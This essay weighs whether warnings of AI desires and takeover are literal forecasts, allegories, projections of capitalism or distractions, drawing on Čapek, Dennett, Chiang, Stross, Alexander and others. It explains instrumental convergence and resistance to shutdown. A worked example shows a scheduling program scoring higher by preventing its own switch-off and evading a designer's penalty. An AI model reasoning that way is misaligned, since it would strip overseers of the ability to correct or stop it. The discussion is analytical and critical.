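# Talk of AI desires and takeover: literal warning, or a way of speaking about present-day harms?

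## What the dispute is about, and what it means to say that an AI wants something

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often say that AI systems will want things, and that what they want may conflict with what we want. The most serious warnings are of a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control, against people's wishes, over matters that people now decide. Philosophers, computer scientists, novelists and company executives disagree about what such talk means and whether it does any good. Some take it literally, while others think it is a way of talking about corporations and automated systems already in use, or that it distracts from them.

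Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made a typical statement in an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking before his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. He said that if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources "towards their own ends, we tend to die as a side effect". The phrase "their own ends" is desire language, which describes an AI system with words such as want, try, prefer or scheme. It is one kind of anthropomorphic language, which is any wording that attributes human abilities or traits to an AI system.

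### Five readings of one sentence

Soares means the sentence literally, as a forecast about machines. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of institutions. The forecast concerns its most severe form, existential risk, which is the risk of an event that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Checking the forecast means looking at how engineers build AI systems, what those systems do in tests and in use, and whether the reasoning behind the forecast holds.

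The allegory claim is that a storyteller knowingly uses an AI takeover to make a point about something that exists now. Evidence for this comes from the story and what its author said about it, not from facts about computers. The claim fits plays and novels better than it fits Soares, who was answering an interviewer's question about whether AI might kill people.

The projection claim holds that people who fear AI takeover are unknowingly describing capitalism or their own companies, as the science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross have suggested in different ways. Those people would deny it, and the claim is hard to test. A resemblance between a feared machine and a company does not show where the fear came from. It would help to know whether the fear tracks people's experience of corporations more closely than it tracks results in AI research.

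Critics who make the distraction claim say that talk of takeover or extinction takes attention and effort away from present harms caused by automated systems already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance, misinformation and lost work. To test this claim about effects, one would compare what newspapers, funders and legislators do with and without the warnings.

The marketing claim is that AI companies spread warnings of takeover because these make their products look powerful. Since this is a claim about motive, internal documents would be the best evidence. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at a related claim, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They saw no evidence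 that the warnings caused this, and thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the worry. But whether warnings bring in money is a separate question from why companies issue them. A company could issue a warning for profit and earn nothing from it, or profit from a warning that its staff sincerely believe.

Several of these readings can be right at once. Suppose an executive warns of takeover because the warning makes the product look impressive, and an editor drops a story about biased benefits software to make room for it. The marketing claim and the distraction claim are both true of that warning, and the machines may still be dangerous. The executive's motive makes the executive's testimony less trustworthy, but it does not weaken the arguments and experiments. A reader who believed in the risk only because someone in the industry said so has therefore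 lost a reason to believe it. Likewise, a proof that AI systems could take over would not show that warning people about it leaves the victims of present harms no worse off.

### *R.U.R.*, a machine revolt about labour

The word "robot" comes from a story that can be read in more than one way. Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 and published in English in 1923, is set in a factory that makes artificial workers out of a substitute for living tissue. The general manager, Domin, asks a visitor, Helena Glory, what sort of worker is best from a practical point of view. She guesses the most honest and hard-working. "The one that is the cheapest," he replies. A placard on his office wall reads "Robots cheapest Labor". The founder's nephew had designed the robots by studying human anatomy and leaving out everything that did not contribute to work.

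Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, traces the word to *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, and reads the play as a critique of mechanisation and how it dehumanises people. The plot supports this reading. Governments buy Robots as soldiers. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Prove You're Not a Robot* describes stockholders clamouring for more production until the Robots issue a manifesto that opens "Robots of the world!", an echo of the communist appeal to workers. The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. In a late exchange reprinted in the journal Blackbird (2022), Alquist says of the shareholders that "their dividends are the ruin of mankind".

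The allegory claim has good support, some of it from the author himself. Jerz (1999), in *RUR*, quotes Čapek telling London critics who had dwelt on the machines that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". But the mechanical and chemical weapons of the First World War had appalled Čapek, and he also told a London paper that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". That remark is about inventions, and he seems to have meant it. His intentions could not settle whether a real factory might one day lose control of what it makes, and the play works as a story about cheap labour either way.

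In one respect *R.U.R.* is a poor guide to what people like Soares are saying, because resentment and ambition drive its plot and neither is part of the argument present-day researchers give. The Robots start out without desires or feelings. They revolt only after the factory's physiologist, to please Helena, secretly makes a few hundred of them more like human beings. One of these, Radius, announces, "I want to be master over others."

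### The literal risk argument

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two ways AI might cause human extinction. In the first, people cause the disaster by accident or misuse, for instance by using an AI system to design a pathogen. In the second, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests. Only the second involves AI desires, so a person could reject all talk of takeover and still think AI catastrophically dangerous. The literal risk argument is the case for the second, and it runs roughly as follows.

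The literal warning begins with the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then found that his food did too. Designers face a similar problem when they give an AI system a target, because the target is a short description of something they could not describe in full. A system that is very good at hitting the target will hit it even where the description doesn't match what they wanted.

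The next step is instrumental convergence, the thesis that "a wide range of ends have common means", as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow puts it. Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2008 from microeconomics. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he reasoned that an efficient goal-directed system will tend to improve its own efficiency, guard its goal against changes, gather resources and avoid being shut down, whatever its main goal is and without anyone programming these tendencies in. Staying in operation matters in this argument only as a means, because the system can achieve most goals only if it is still running. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the thesis and paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we cannot count on a more intelligent system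 to see that its goal is silly and drop it.

Resistance to correction follows from the first two steps. When people notice that the system is doing something they did not intend, they try to switch it off or give it a new goal. Either change makes the old goal less likely to be achieved, so a system that selects actions by how well they serve that goal has a reason to resist.

The last part of the argument concerns ability, since people can simply overrule a weak system that resists. Swoboda and colleagues give the version in which an AI system improves its own intelligence, uses the gain to improve it further, and ends up so far ahead of humans in planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses in other systems that nobody can regain control. The mathematician I. J. Good described this intelligence explosion in 1965. The explosion is not strictly necessary to the argument, since slower progress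 to the same level would be enough. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky discuss in their book how training might give a system goals of its own.

Philosophers have mostly criticized the middle of this argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even if self-preservation would help an agent achieve some goal, the agent may not be likely to pursue it. The agent may also have the goal of respecting what people prefer, and surviving could conflict with that. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that showing power is useful to an agent does not show that the agent will seek all of it. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks to get it, and almost nobody seeks total and permanent control over humanity.

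These are good objections, and they rule out the simple claim that nearly any goal leads to takeover. They leave a narrower claim, that a system is dangerous in this way if its goal is open-ended, it has no other goal that protects people strongly enough, and it has a real chance of winning. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formulated the thesis in decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, and reached a roughly similar conclusion. He finds some truth in the thesis but perhaps limited use for prediction, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options carries more power without knowing its final goals. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This is awkward for both sides, because the thesis is least informative about weak systems, which people can study safely,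 and most informative about systems that could gain such power, which people would least like to test.

### Wanting as a way of predicting

Every step in the argument refers to a system's goals, but none refers to feelings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about a machine's goals without first deciding what goes on inside it. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagined someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move.

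She could take the physical stance and trace currents through the circuits. This works in principle, but in practice people reserve it for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged machine will do nothing. She could take the design stance, read the program, and assume that it runs as written. Or she could take the intentional stance, ask which move would be most rational given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and the computer's information about the board, and expect that move. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for anyone, including their designers, to predict from the physical or design stance.

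He wrote that it is a small step from there to calling the computer's information its beliefs and its goals its desires. Under his definition, a person can predict the machine by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has them. The prediction is the same whether she speaks of desires or of "goal-specifications". Someone who dislikes the vocabulary can "refuse to adopt the Intentional stance toward the computer, and accept its checkmates".

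Dennett later put this more strongly, writing in 2009 that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes the line and thinks it makes agency depend too much on the observer. He takes successful prediction to be evidence of agency rather than what agency consists of, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. He defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states, and so finds good reason to ascribe desires to many AI systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys several philosophical theories of desire and concludes that almost all of them allow that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, have desires. One of these theories, Robert Stalnaker's, also makes no mention of feeling and says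 that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

The standard objection is that a thing can behave as if it had a mind without having one. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* illustrates this with an imaginary machine. A person can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could in principle record every string that reads as a conversation in which one party talks sense. At each turn, the machine finds a recorded string that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next sentence. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

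Block's example shows that behaviour alone cannot prove a mind. It is less relevant to actual AI systems, which produce answers to questions that no programmer foresaw, and Block accepts that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems could be intelligent in its own right. The example also does little to weaken the literal risk argument, since a look-up table of winning chess replies would still win at chess. Whether a machine has a mind matters a great deal when we are deciding whether to blame it or be kind to it, but much less when we are asking whether it will let us turn it off.

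List also discusses a more damaging worry, that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or differently worded prompts. If an apparent goal disappears when someone rephrases the request, it is no guide to what the system would do with more power, in the unobserved situations that takeover forecasts describe. Such forecasts therefore need stable goals, and Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a way to recognise them. Saying that a thermostat wanted the room at 65 degrees and thought closing a switch would get it there adds little, because a single mechanism accounts for every case. It is more useful to say that an animal wants food when it seeks food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells, because a purely physiological description would miss what those movements have in common. By the same test, "the AI wants X" is informative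 when a system reaches X by varied routes and finds a new one after somebody blocks the old.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects all such talk. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he wrote that a computer follows instructions, that any goal-oriented behaviour is a property of its training, and that treating computational systems as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". He worries more about how people will use AI. He is right that complexity is not evidence of desire. But the literal risk argument requires only that a system tend to pursue goals, even if that tendency comes from training.

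### A scheduling program and a recommender system

A small invented case shows how much of this is arithmetic. A firm has a program that runs jobs overnight, and its score is the number of tasks finished by morning. If it stays on it finishes 100. If someone switches it off at the start of the night it finishes none, and the chance of that is 30%. Say the program can either leave the switch alone or do something that prevents a switch-off, and that it selects whichever action has the higher expected score:

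- Leaving the switch alone gives 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70.
- Preventing the switch-off gives 100.

Preventing the switch-off raises the program's expected score as long as it takes less than 30 tasks' worth of effort. The program doesn't need to fear being switched off for this to hold, and the calculation would be the same if the score counted parcels or poems. This is a small example of instrumental convergence. If the chance of a switch-off were 1%, prevention would be worth at most one task, and a program with any better use for its time would leave the switch alone.

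The designers can change this result by subtracting 50 points for interfering with the switch. Preventing a switch-off then scores 50, leaving the switch alone scores 70, and the program leaves it alone. This is a numerical example of the several-goals objection. But the penalty covers only what the designers thought to call interference. Suppose the program can also prevent a switch-off by starting a job that looks too urgent for the night operator to interrupt. If the penalty does not cover this, prevention scores 100 again, and the designers still face the difficulty of specifying goals.

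The example also assumes that the program's predictions include the switch and that the program can do something that affects the switch. Neither is true of most scheduling software, so it does nothing to prevent being switched off.

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees, usually to raise a measure such as viewing time. Suppose one can show a user either of two clips, and she will watch the clip it shows to the end or not at all. There is a 50% chance that she will watch a six-minute bicycle repair lesson, which makes 3 expected minutes, and a 40% chance that she will watch a ten-minute rumour about a local crime, which makes 4. The system shows her the rumour, though she might well have chosen the lesson if asked, and no engineer wrote an instruction to spread rumours. Saying "the app wants to keep her watching" is a fair way to predict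 what it will show her next.

So far the two programs are alike, in that each selects the action with the highest expected score, and each score leaves out something people care about. The recommender also causes a kind of harm that already happens. But the parallel covers only the first part of the literal risk argument. The recommender picks from a list of clips, and none of those choices can stop an engineer from switching it off. Its score also covers only the next few minutes. A system that scored whole months of viewing would come a little closer to the risk described in the argument, because it could raise its score by changing the user's tastes. Still, if an engineer replaces viewing time with user ratings, the recommender in this example will rank clips by ratings from then on, and any resistance to the change will come from the managers who sell advertising by the minute, not from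 the program.

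## Chiang, Stross and "Why We Fear AI": takeover stories as fears of capitalism

Some managers keep a recommender maximizing viewing time because they sell advertising by the minute. Several writers are very worried about this kind of behavior on a larger scale. They make the projection claim, that people who fear AI takeover are unknowingly describing companies. Ted Chiang, who wrote the story behind the film *Arrival*, made the best-known case for this claim in his BuzzFeed News essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017).

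### Chiang's strawberry fields

Chiang started from an example that Elon Musk had given to Vanity Fair earlier that year. An AI assigned to pick strawberries redesigns itself to pick more, and eventually concludes that it can maximise its output by destroying civilisation and turning the whole Earth into strawberry fields. The AI is not hostile to people, who die as a side effect.

Chiang thought most people find this absurd, and he asked why a surprising number of technologists do not. He answered that they are used to organisations that behave this way, such as startups that hope to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors until they have a monopoly, whatever the damage. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. People who forecast AI disasters also assume that an off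 switch would be useless against a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human. Chiang compared this to the assumption, held for two decades by people in the internet business, that governments had no jurisdiction over them.

Chiang thought the most important similarity between corporations and the AI in these stories was that both lack "insight", the psychologist's word for recognising one's own condition. He used to find it odd that the AI could solve problems no human could, yet never stopped to ask whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations are like this. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and pushes them to replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever the market decides.

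Chiang thought the warnings expressed a sincere fear, but one aimed at the wrong thing. If tech companies were using them as a distraction, he reasoned, Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. He argued that Musk and Bill Gates assume a superintelligent AI will stop at nothing because that was their own attitude, and that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". His fairly mild remedy was for companies to keep capitalism, rethink how they practise it, and behave better than the AIs they fear.

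He widened the claim in 2021, when the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about people who worry that superintelligent AI will kill us all. According to the transcript that a blog reposted as *Interview: Ted Chiang* (2022), he replied that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and that the same is true of most fears of technology. He thought people would worry much less about a new technology if the entire world ran on the principles of Denmark or another Scandinavian country, with universal health care, child care for everyone and maybe a basic income. In his view, most of the worry is that corporations will use the technology to cut costs by laying people off.

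This is a good test for the fear of losing one's job. But Klein had asked about machines killing everyone, and free child care wouldn't affect whether a capable machine would let its operators switch it off. A gentler economy might still reduce the danger, if companies under less pressure built such machines more slowly or tested them for longer. But then the machines would be dangerous in themselves and capitalism would be increasing the danger, which is a different claim from Chiang's.

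Earlier in the interview he did give a reason to doubt a takeover. He said software was still simpler than an amoeba, and he expected it to reach the level of an ant, then a mouse, a dog and a chimpanzee. Long before any machine could threaten us, he argued, we would have machines that could suffer, and we would treat them badly. This argument doesn't depend on capitalism, and it has aged poorly. In *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo* (2025), the left-wing critic Nicolas Villarreal mentions that a chatbot helped him write a useful program in a few days, in a programming language he hardly knew. A chimpanzee couldn't have given him that help, even if chimpanzees do other things better than chatbots.

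### Stross and slow AI

Charles Stross made the same comparison independently. He had been writing about it since 2010, and came across Chiang's essay halfway through writing a keynote for the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. He gave the talk in December 2017 and published it as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018).

Stross jokes that we have had AI for centuries, because corporations are "very old, very slow AIs". They are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they pursue goals. A company can replace any employee, including the chief executive, much as a body replaces its cells. One company's stated goal is to make beer and another's is to sell life insurance, but both have to bring in money, because otherwise they go bankrupt or a bigger company buys them. Stross identifies this as instrumental convergence. A company needs revenue to pursue its goal,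 just as the overnight scheduling program needed to stay switched on to pursue its own.

His longest example is the car. Selling cars in large numbers takes roads, petrol stations and laws against jaywalking, so companies lobby and sometimes bribe to get them. About 1.25 million people a year die in road accidents as a side effect. Stross credits regulation with seat belts and crumple zones. But regulators have to recruit people who understand the industry, and most of those people come from it and may go easy on it. Regulators are also slow. By the time the European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a taxi service, the company was eight years old and had spread around the world.

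Stross teased Musk too, calling his fear of a runaway maximiser "mirror-blind" because Musk runs companies designed to maximise returns to shareholders. Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) presented Stross's talk as claiming that captains of industry project fears of their own businesses onto computers. That fairly describes the jibe at Musk, but most of the talk does not depend on anyone's unconscious. Stross wanted to use the track record of corporations to forecast the effects of AI. He argued that law works badly against companies that lobby and bribe, and will work even worse against "true AIs", which change too fast for courts to keep up.

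He went on to give four examples of AI applications that he thought would do more damage than the old corporations had:

- propaganda that uses social media data to target individual voters
- fake video, so good that by 2027 nobody would be able to trust footage without a cryptographic signature
- apps that learn to be as addictive as possible
- apps that use people's locations to direct mobs at them, whose developers are pursuing a target and need not hate anyone

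All of these are specific enough to check, which is more than one can say for a diagnosis of Musk.

Stross rejected the singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will abruptly transform the world. He thought its believers had reinvented Christianity, and he saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was on the way. But he took the likeness between AI and corporations as a reason to expect trouble, not as evidence that AI is safe.

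### Does the likeness count against the risk?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He began by agreeing that capitalism and superintelligent AI are alike. Evolution optimises for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and none of them optimises for the whole range of things that people value. Facebook's staff, he argued, know that users enjoy meaningful offline relationships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A future superintelligence would probably also know what people value and have no incentive to act on it.

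He objected to treating the likeness as evidence that fears of AI are absurd. Fusion power stations would resemble stars because the same process goes on in both. It would be very strange to conclude that stars are the real fusion power stations and so nobody will ever build one on Earth.

I think this is right, and Chiang's own example makes it stronger.

Chiang found it hard to believe that a very intelligent machine would never ask whether its plan was a good idea. Yet the corporations he describes are full of intelligent people who could ask that question, and by his account the corporations carry on regardless. If so, intelligence somewhere in a system is not enough to moderate what the system does. Companies fail to restrain themselves because of competition and pay, and a machine's failure would have a different cause, so the example proves nothing about machines. But it does make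 the lack of insight that puzzled Chiang easier to understand.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made the same complaint more briefly in *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018). He summarised Chiang as arguing that superintelligent AI and capitalism both relentlessly optimise for something that doesn't quite match human well-being, and that since only capitalism exists now, only capitalism is dangerous. He called that conclusion a non sequitur. One could repair the argument by adding that superintelligent AI is too far off to worry about, and Chiang hinted at this when he wrote that robots were a long way from walking into your kitchen and cooking scrambled eggs. But the argument would then rest entirely on that forecast, and the comparison with capitalism could be dropped.

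Alexander also had a professional objection to the talk of projection. He gave the example of an amateur therapist who hears a woman say that her husband hates their children, decides that she unconsciously hates them herself, and is then shocked to learn that the husband has been abusing them. He argued that looking for resemblances always produces a plausible story, and he made up a few to show this. In one, physicists imagine stars that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists such as Einstein help science departments suck up money that should go to the humanities, yet black holes are real. Stross's comparison of the singularity to Christianity has the same weakness, since a forecast can resemble a religion and still come true.

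People may still project. But a resemblance is easy to find, so anyone who alleges projection needs more evidence, such as a finding that people who have run ruthless companies fear AI more than others who know as much about it.

Chiang's version also depends on the fear having come from Silicon Valley, and Alexander pointed out that it did not. He traced the theory to Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. Villarreal, who shares much of Chiang's suspicion of capitalism, traces the fear to isolated teenagers interested in science who met on internet forums such as LessWrong. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion almost two decades before Zuckerberg was born.

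Chiang could fall back on a smaller claim, that the idea appealed to billionaires because of how they run their companies. That might well explain why Musk took it up, but it would have no bearing on whether the idea is correct, just as Hollywood's conduct, in Alexander's comparison, has no bearing on whether global warming is real.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. komponisto commented on the post that Chiang was really writing about capitalism and used the billionaires' fear to show what is wrong with it. On this reading, the essay takes no position on whether AI is dangerous. Another reader suggested worrying about both AI and capitalism, since capitalism could get out of control with even the relatively dumb AI of 2018.

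This defence fits most of the essay, which ends with advice to companies, but not all of it. Chiang also wrote that we don't need to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI research division, and that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems too abstract for humans. These are claims about AI, and a reader could reject them while accepting everything he wrote about Uber and Facebook.

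A commenter called Sniffnoy noticed that Alexander had not answered the point about vagueness, and others in the thread answered it. One wrote that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it is odd to assume that most of them would be safe to live with. Another argued that Chiang's mathematician, if he cared only about proving theorems and had the power, would turn the atoms in your body into more of his brain so that he could prove better ones. This is instrumental convergence again. Chiang had offered the mathematician as an example of a harmless machine, but he is harmless only if we also assume that he has other goals, such as caring about people, or that he lacks power.

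### A will that belongs to nobody

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, whose backgrounds are in cognitive science, linguistics and machine learning, developed Chiang's remark into a theory in *Why We Fear AI* (2025). They say the remark needs to account for social class. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has warned that AI is an existential risk and has also funded companies that apply it to weapons. He is more likely to use the technology on others than to have it used on him, so his fear of AI can't be the same as a dockworker's. Blix and Glimmer think marketing partly explains the takeover stories, but not why the stories catch on with people who have nothing to sell.

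Their theory starts with oil. Humanity has gained the power to change the climate and lost the power not to change it, although nobody seems to have chosen this. The directors of an oil company decide how much to pump, so in one sense they are the ones who want the drilling. But a chief executive who delivers less profit than expected soon loses the job, and a less profitable company loses ground to its competitors. The usual excuse is therefore "If we don't do it, someone else will." Blix and Glimmer describe the drive to profit as "simultaneously somebody's and nobody's". An oil well is a tool that can extract oil, but it must do so when it is also capital, which is property that has to earn more property.

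The cultural critic Mark Fisher thought the centrelessness of global capitalism was "radically unthinkable", because in ordinary life a will belongs to a person. We keep assuming that somebody is in charge, even when we know that nobody is.

Chatbots trigger a similar habit. Blix and Glimmer's source here is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. People understand language by guessing what the speaker has in mind. When someone at dinner asks whether you can pass the salt, for example, you work out that they want it. People can't stop guessing even when the words come from a program that assembles plausible text.

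So people experience a drive to profit and then read a chatbot's text, and neither has anybody behind it. Blix and Glimmer think we imagine a single mind behind both. In their account, this mind speaks through the chatbot and always wants more. It resembles capital because capital is the only form in which people have so far met technology that seems to act on its own.

The theory is ingenious, and it avoids some of Chiang's problems because it doesn't accuse anyone in particular. "Why We Fear AI" itself calls it a suspicion. Villarreal disputes its account of the drive to profit. He argues that capitalists can defy the logic of capital when they aren't competing too much, because they can then decide together whether to invest, and he thinks they have done so for decades while industry decayed. If he is right, capitalists have more control than the theory allows.

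A bigger problem with the claim about the missing author is that the theory explains why readers would imagine a mind behind the text even if there were none, but isn't evidence that there is none. Yet in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, an essay from the same year, Blix and Glimmer list thinking, having desires, plotting and scheming as things that people wrongly attribute to language models. Besides, the literal risk argument requires only a system that tends to pursue goals, which an observer can look for without reading anything into the system's prose.

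### Paperclips

Blix and Glimmer apply the theory to the most famous takeover story, a thought experiment usually credited to Bostrom. A superintelligent AI has the single aim of making paperclips. It can improve itself but can't change its aim, so it turns essentially the whole Earth, including the people, into paperclips. The product is deliberately trivial because the story is meant to show that a harmless goal can be fatal when a powerful system pursues it without limit.

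Blix and Glimmer read this story as a factory version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the Goethe poem that Disney filmed with Mickey Mouse. The apprentice enchants brooms to carry water, doesn't know how to stop them, and floods the place. Blix and Glimmer had already compared the brooms to oil wells, which also keep going because more is always better. A factory that can't stop producing is a good picture of production for profit, yet people who tell the story blame superintelligence and don't ask why the tool has the same endless desire as a boardroom.

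They are right to find it odd that people rarely ask who owns the machine. Someone, likely a company racing its rivals, gave it a goal with no upper limit and put it to work before checking what it would do. Most tellings of the story would be better if they included this part of their reading.

The capitalist reading is less convincing as an account of what the paperclip story is about. Profit depends on what other people will pay, and a company that set out to cover the Earth in paperclips would drive their price to nothing long before it killed its customers. A reader on MetaFilter made a similar objection to Stross in the thread *Dude you broke the future* (2018), writing that corporations adapt to feedback from other corporations and the rest of society, whereas the paperclip machine has a goal with no connection to anything outside it. The story would also work just as well without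 a profit motive, for example if a health ministry had asked for vaccine doses or a monastery for candles.

The plot is also older than capitalism. Goethe took it from Lucian, a satirist who wrote in Greek in the second century, and people evidently enjoyed a story about a servant that follows its instructions too well even then. Blix and Glimmer could reply that each age has its own reasons for retelling a story and that ours has to do with profit. That may be true, but then we can't infer the reason from the plot alone.

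### Why the stories resonate, and whether they are true

Later in the book, in a sentence quoted in Working Library's *Promises and perils*, Blix and Glimmer write that stories about AI ring true because they reflect people's real experiences of technology and capitalism, and "not because the AI is poised to hunt all of us down". The sentence combines an explanation of why audiences respond to takeover stories with a claim about machines, that superintelligence is not the real issue. These two claims need different evidence.

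The claim about audiences could well be true. A warehouse worker who takes orders from software all day has an obvious reason to find a story about machine rule believable. Alexander's reply mostly does not affect this claim. If companies and AI systems are alike as optimisers, people who have suffered from companies would be quick to recognise the danger in AI systems. It also doesn't matter where Bostrom was working when he had the idea, because the claim is about his readers.

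Alexander's warning about resemblances does apply. Almost everyone has some experience of capitalism, so almost any popular story will match some part of it. To test the theory, researchers would have to check whether the fear varies as the theory predicts. For example, they could study whether people fear takeover more where jobs are insecure than they do in Denmark, and whether warehouse workers and their managers fear different machines.

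Blix and Glimmer do make a prediction of the second sort. They report that Amazon automated the monitoring of workers who shelve goods before it automated the shelving itself, because monitoring was easier. They say it is the monitoring software that reminds people of Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, because it has power over people, and those high in the hierarchy dread being treated like those at the bottom. Villarreal doubts this, and suggests reading the comments under any video of a walking robot from Boston Dynamics. He thinks people fear general abilities that anyone could use for any purpose, so a more dexterous robot worries them more. Neither side offers a survey, though one would not be difficult to run.

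But Alexander's first point applies in full to the claim about machines, because why a story appeals to people and whether it is true are separate questions. A film about a plague might frighten commuters because they hate crowded trains, but that would not make the virus any less infectious. To show that superintelligence isn't the real issue, Blix and Glimmer would have to argue that machines will not become capable enough, will not pursue goals, or will be easy to correct. Villarreal complains that the book never really takes seriously the large literature that argues the opposite. He agrees with Blix and Glimmer about a lot, including the use of AI for surveillance, so he is not objecting as a defender of the industry.

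Their account of capitalism could be useful to people who take the literal warning seriously. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, about an article written for a socialist magazine, accepts that superintelligent AI may be dangerous and argues that the profit motive makes it harder to stop. An AI capable of threatening humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so its owners would fight any attempt to unplug it, and unplugging it might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. On this view, people can reasonably fear both the company and the AI, because the company would protect the AI until it could protect itself.

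### How companies differ from AI systems

Companies differ from AI most obviously in speed, which matters when using them as evidence about AI. A company acts at the pace of meetings, contracts and building work, and even at that pace, courts took eight years to classify Uber. Software can act much faster, which is why Stross expected AI to be harder to regulate than the corporations he was complaining about.

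Companies also consist of people. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike, and directors have children who will live in whatever world the company leaves behind. Chiang and Alexander both observed that these people often fail to restrain the company, but it still can't do anything that all of them refuse to do. A company also couldn't survive the death of everyone, because it would have no workers, customers or shareholders. An AI system needs people only until it can run the power stations and make the chips without them.

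A company also differs from a program in that it owes its existence to law. In Britain, Parliament set up a register of companies in 1844, and a court can fine a company, freeze its bank account or dissolve it. A company's wealth is a set of legal claims, which would be worthless if nobody enforced them. A program will run on any suitable computer whether or not the law recognises it, and getting rid of it requires finding the copies. For now this difference matters less than it might, because companies own the leading AI systems and the law can reach the systems through their owners. But this depends on how well the law controls those companies, and Stross and Chiang both think it controls them poorly.

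These differences suggest that a capable AI with bad goals would be harder to control than a company. But it could be easier to control in one important way, because engineers can copy an AI system, test the copy, change its score and train it again. Nobody can do anything like that to Facebook. How much this helps depends on whether the tests show what the system would do outside them, and whether the engineers get to act on the results before the company sells the product.

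### Doctorow's version in 2026

By June 2026, much of the argument had moved to share prices. In an interview that month, published in Salon as *AI doomerism is misplaced*, the science fiction writer and activist Cory Doctorow argued that investors value a growing company's shares far more highly than those of a company that has stopped growing. A company that already has most of its possible customers therefore needs a new promise of growth, and AI is the latest. Doctorow is impatient with people on the left who call endless growth the ideology of a tumour, because he thinks executives have perfectly rational reasons to pursue it. His account resembles Blix and Glimmer's account of the drive to profit, but is easier to check because share prices are public.

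He still speculates about the minds of the rich, but more about their hopes than their fears. In his account, a boss suspects that the business could run without him but not without the staff, who keep explaining why his ideas won't work. The appeal of AI to this boss is a workplace without workers. This is entertaining and sounds plausible, but Alexander's warning about amateur therapists applies to it as much as it did to Chiang.

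Asked about machines that kill, Doctorow brings up *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a military computer almost starts a nuclear war because it thinks it is playing a game. His own childhood fear was that sensors might mistake a flock of seagulls for missiles and trigger an automatic launch, followed by an automatic reply. He allows that the film may have been a parable, which gave the system a mind so that people would reconsider automating their own extinction. This is the allegory claim, and it fits *WarGames* well. He concludes that the problem is the nuclear weapons, whether or not AI is in charge of them. Getting rid of the weapons would prevent the accidental launch he feared. But the literal risk argument is about systems that would look for a way around an officer who cancels the launch, which a radar that mistakes seagulls for missiles would not do.

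His strongest point is that armies and companies can use AI as what he calls an accountability sink, something to point at when people ask who was responsible. If an army blows up a hospital, he wants a war crimes tribunal for those who did it, whether or not they asked an AI first. This is a practical objection to some desire language, because saying "the AI chose the target" can help an officer avoid a trial, even if it fairly describes how the software works.

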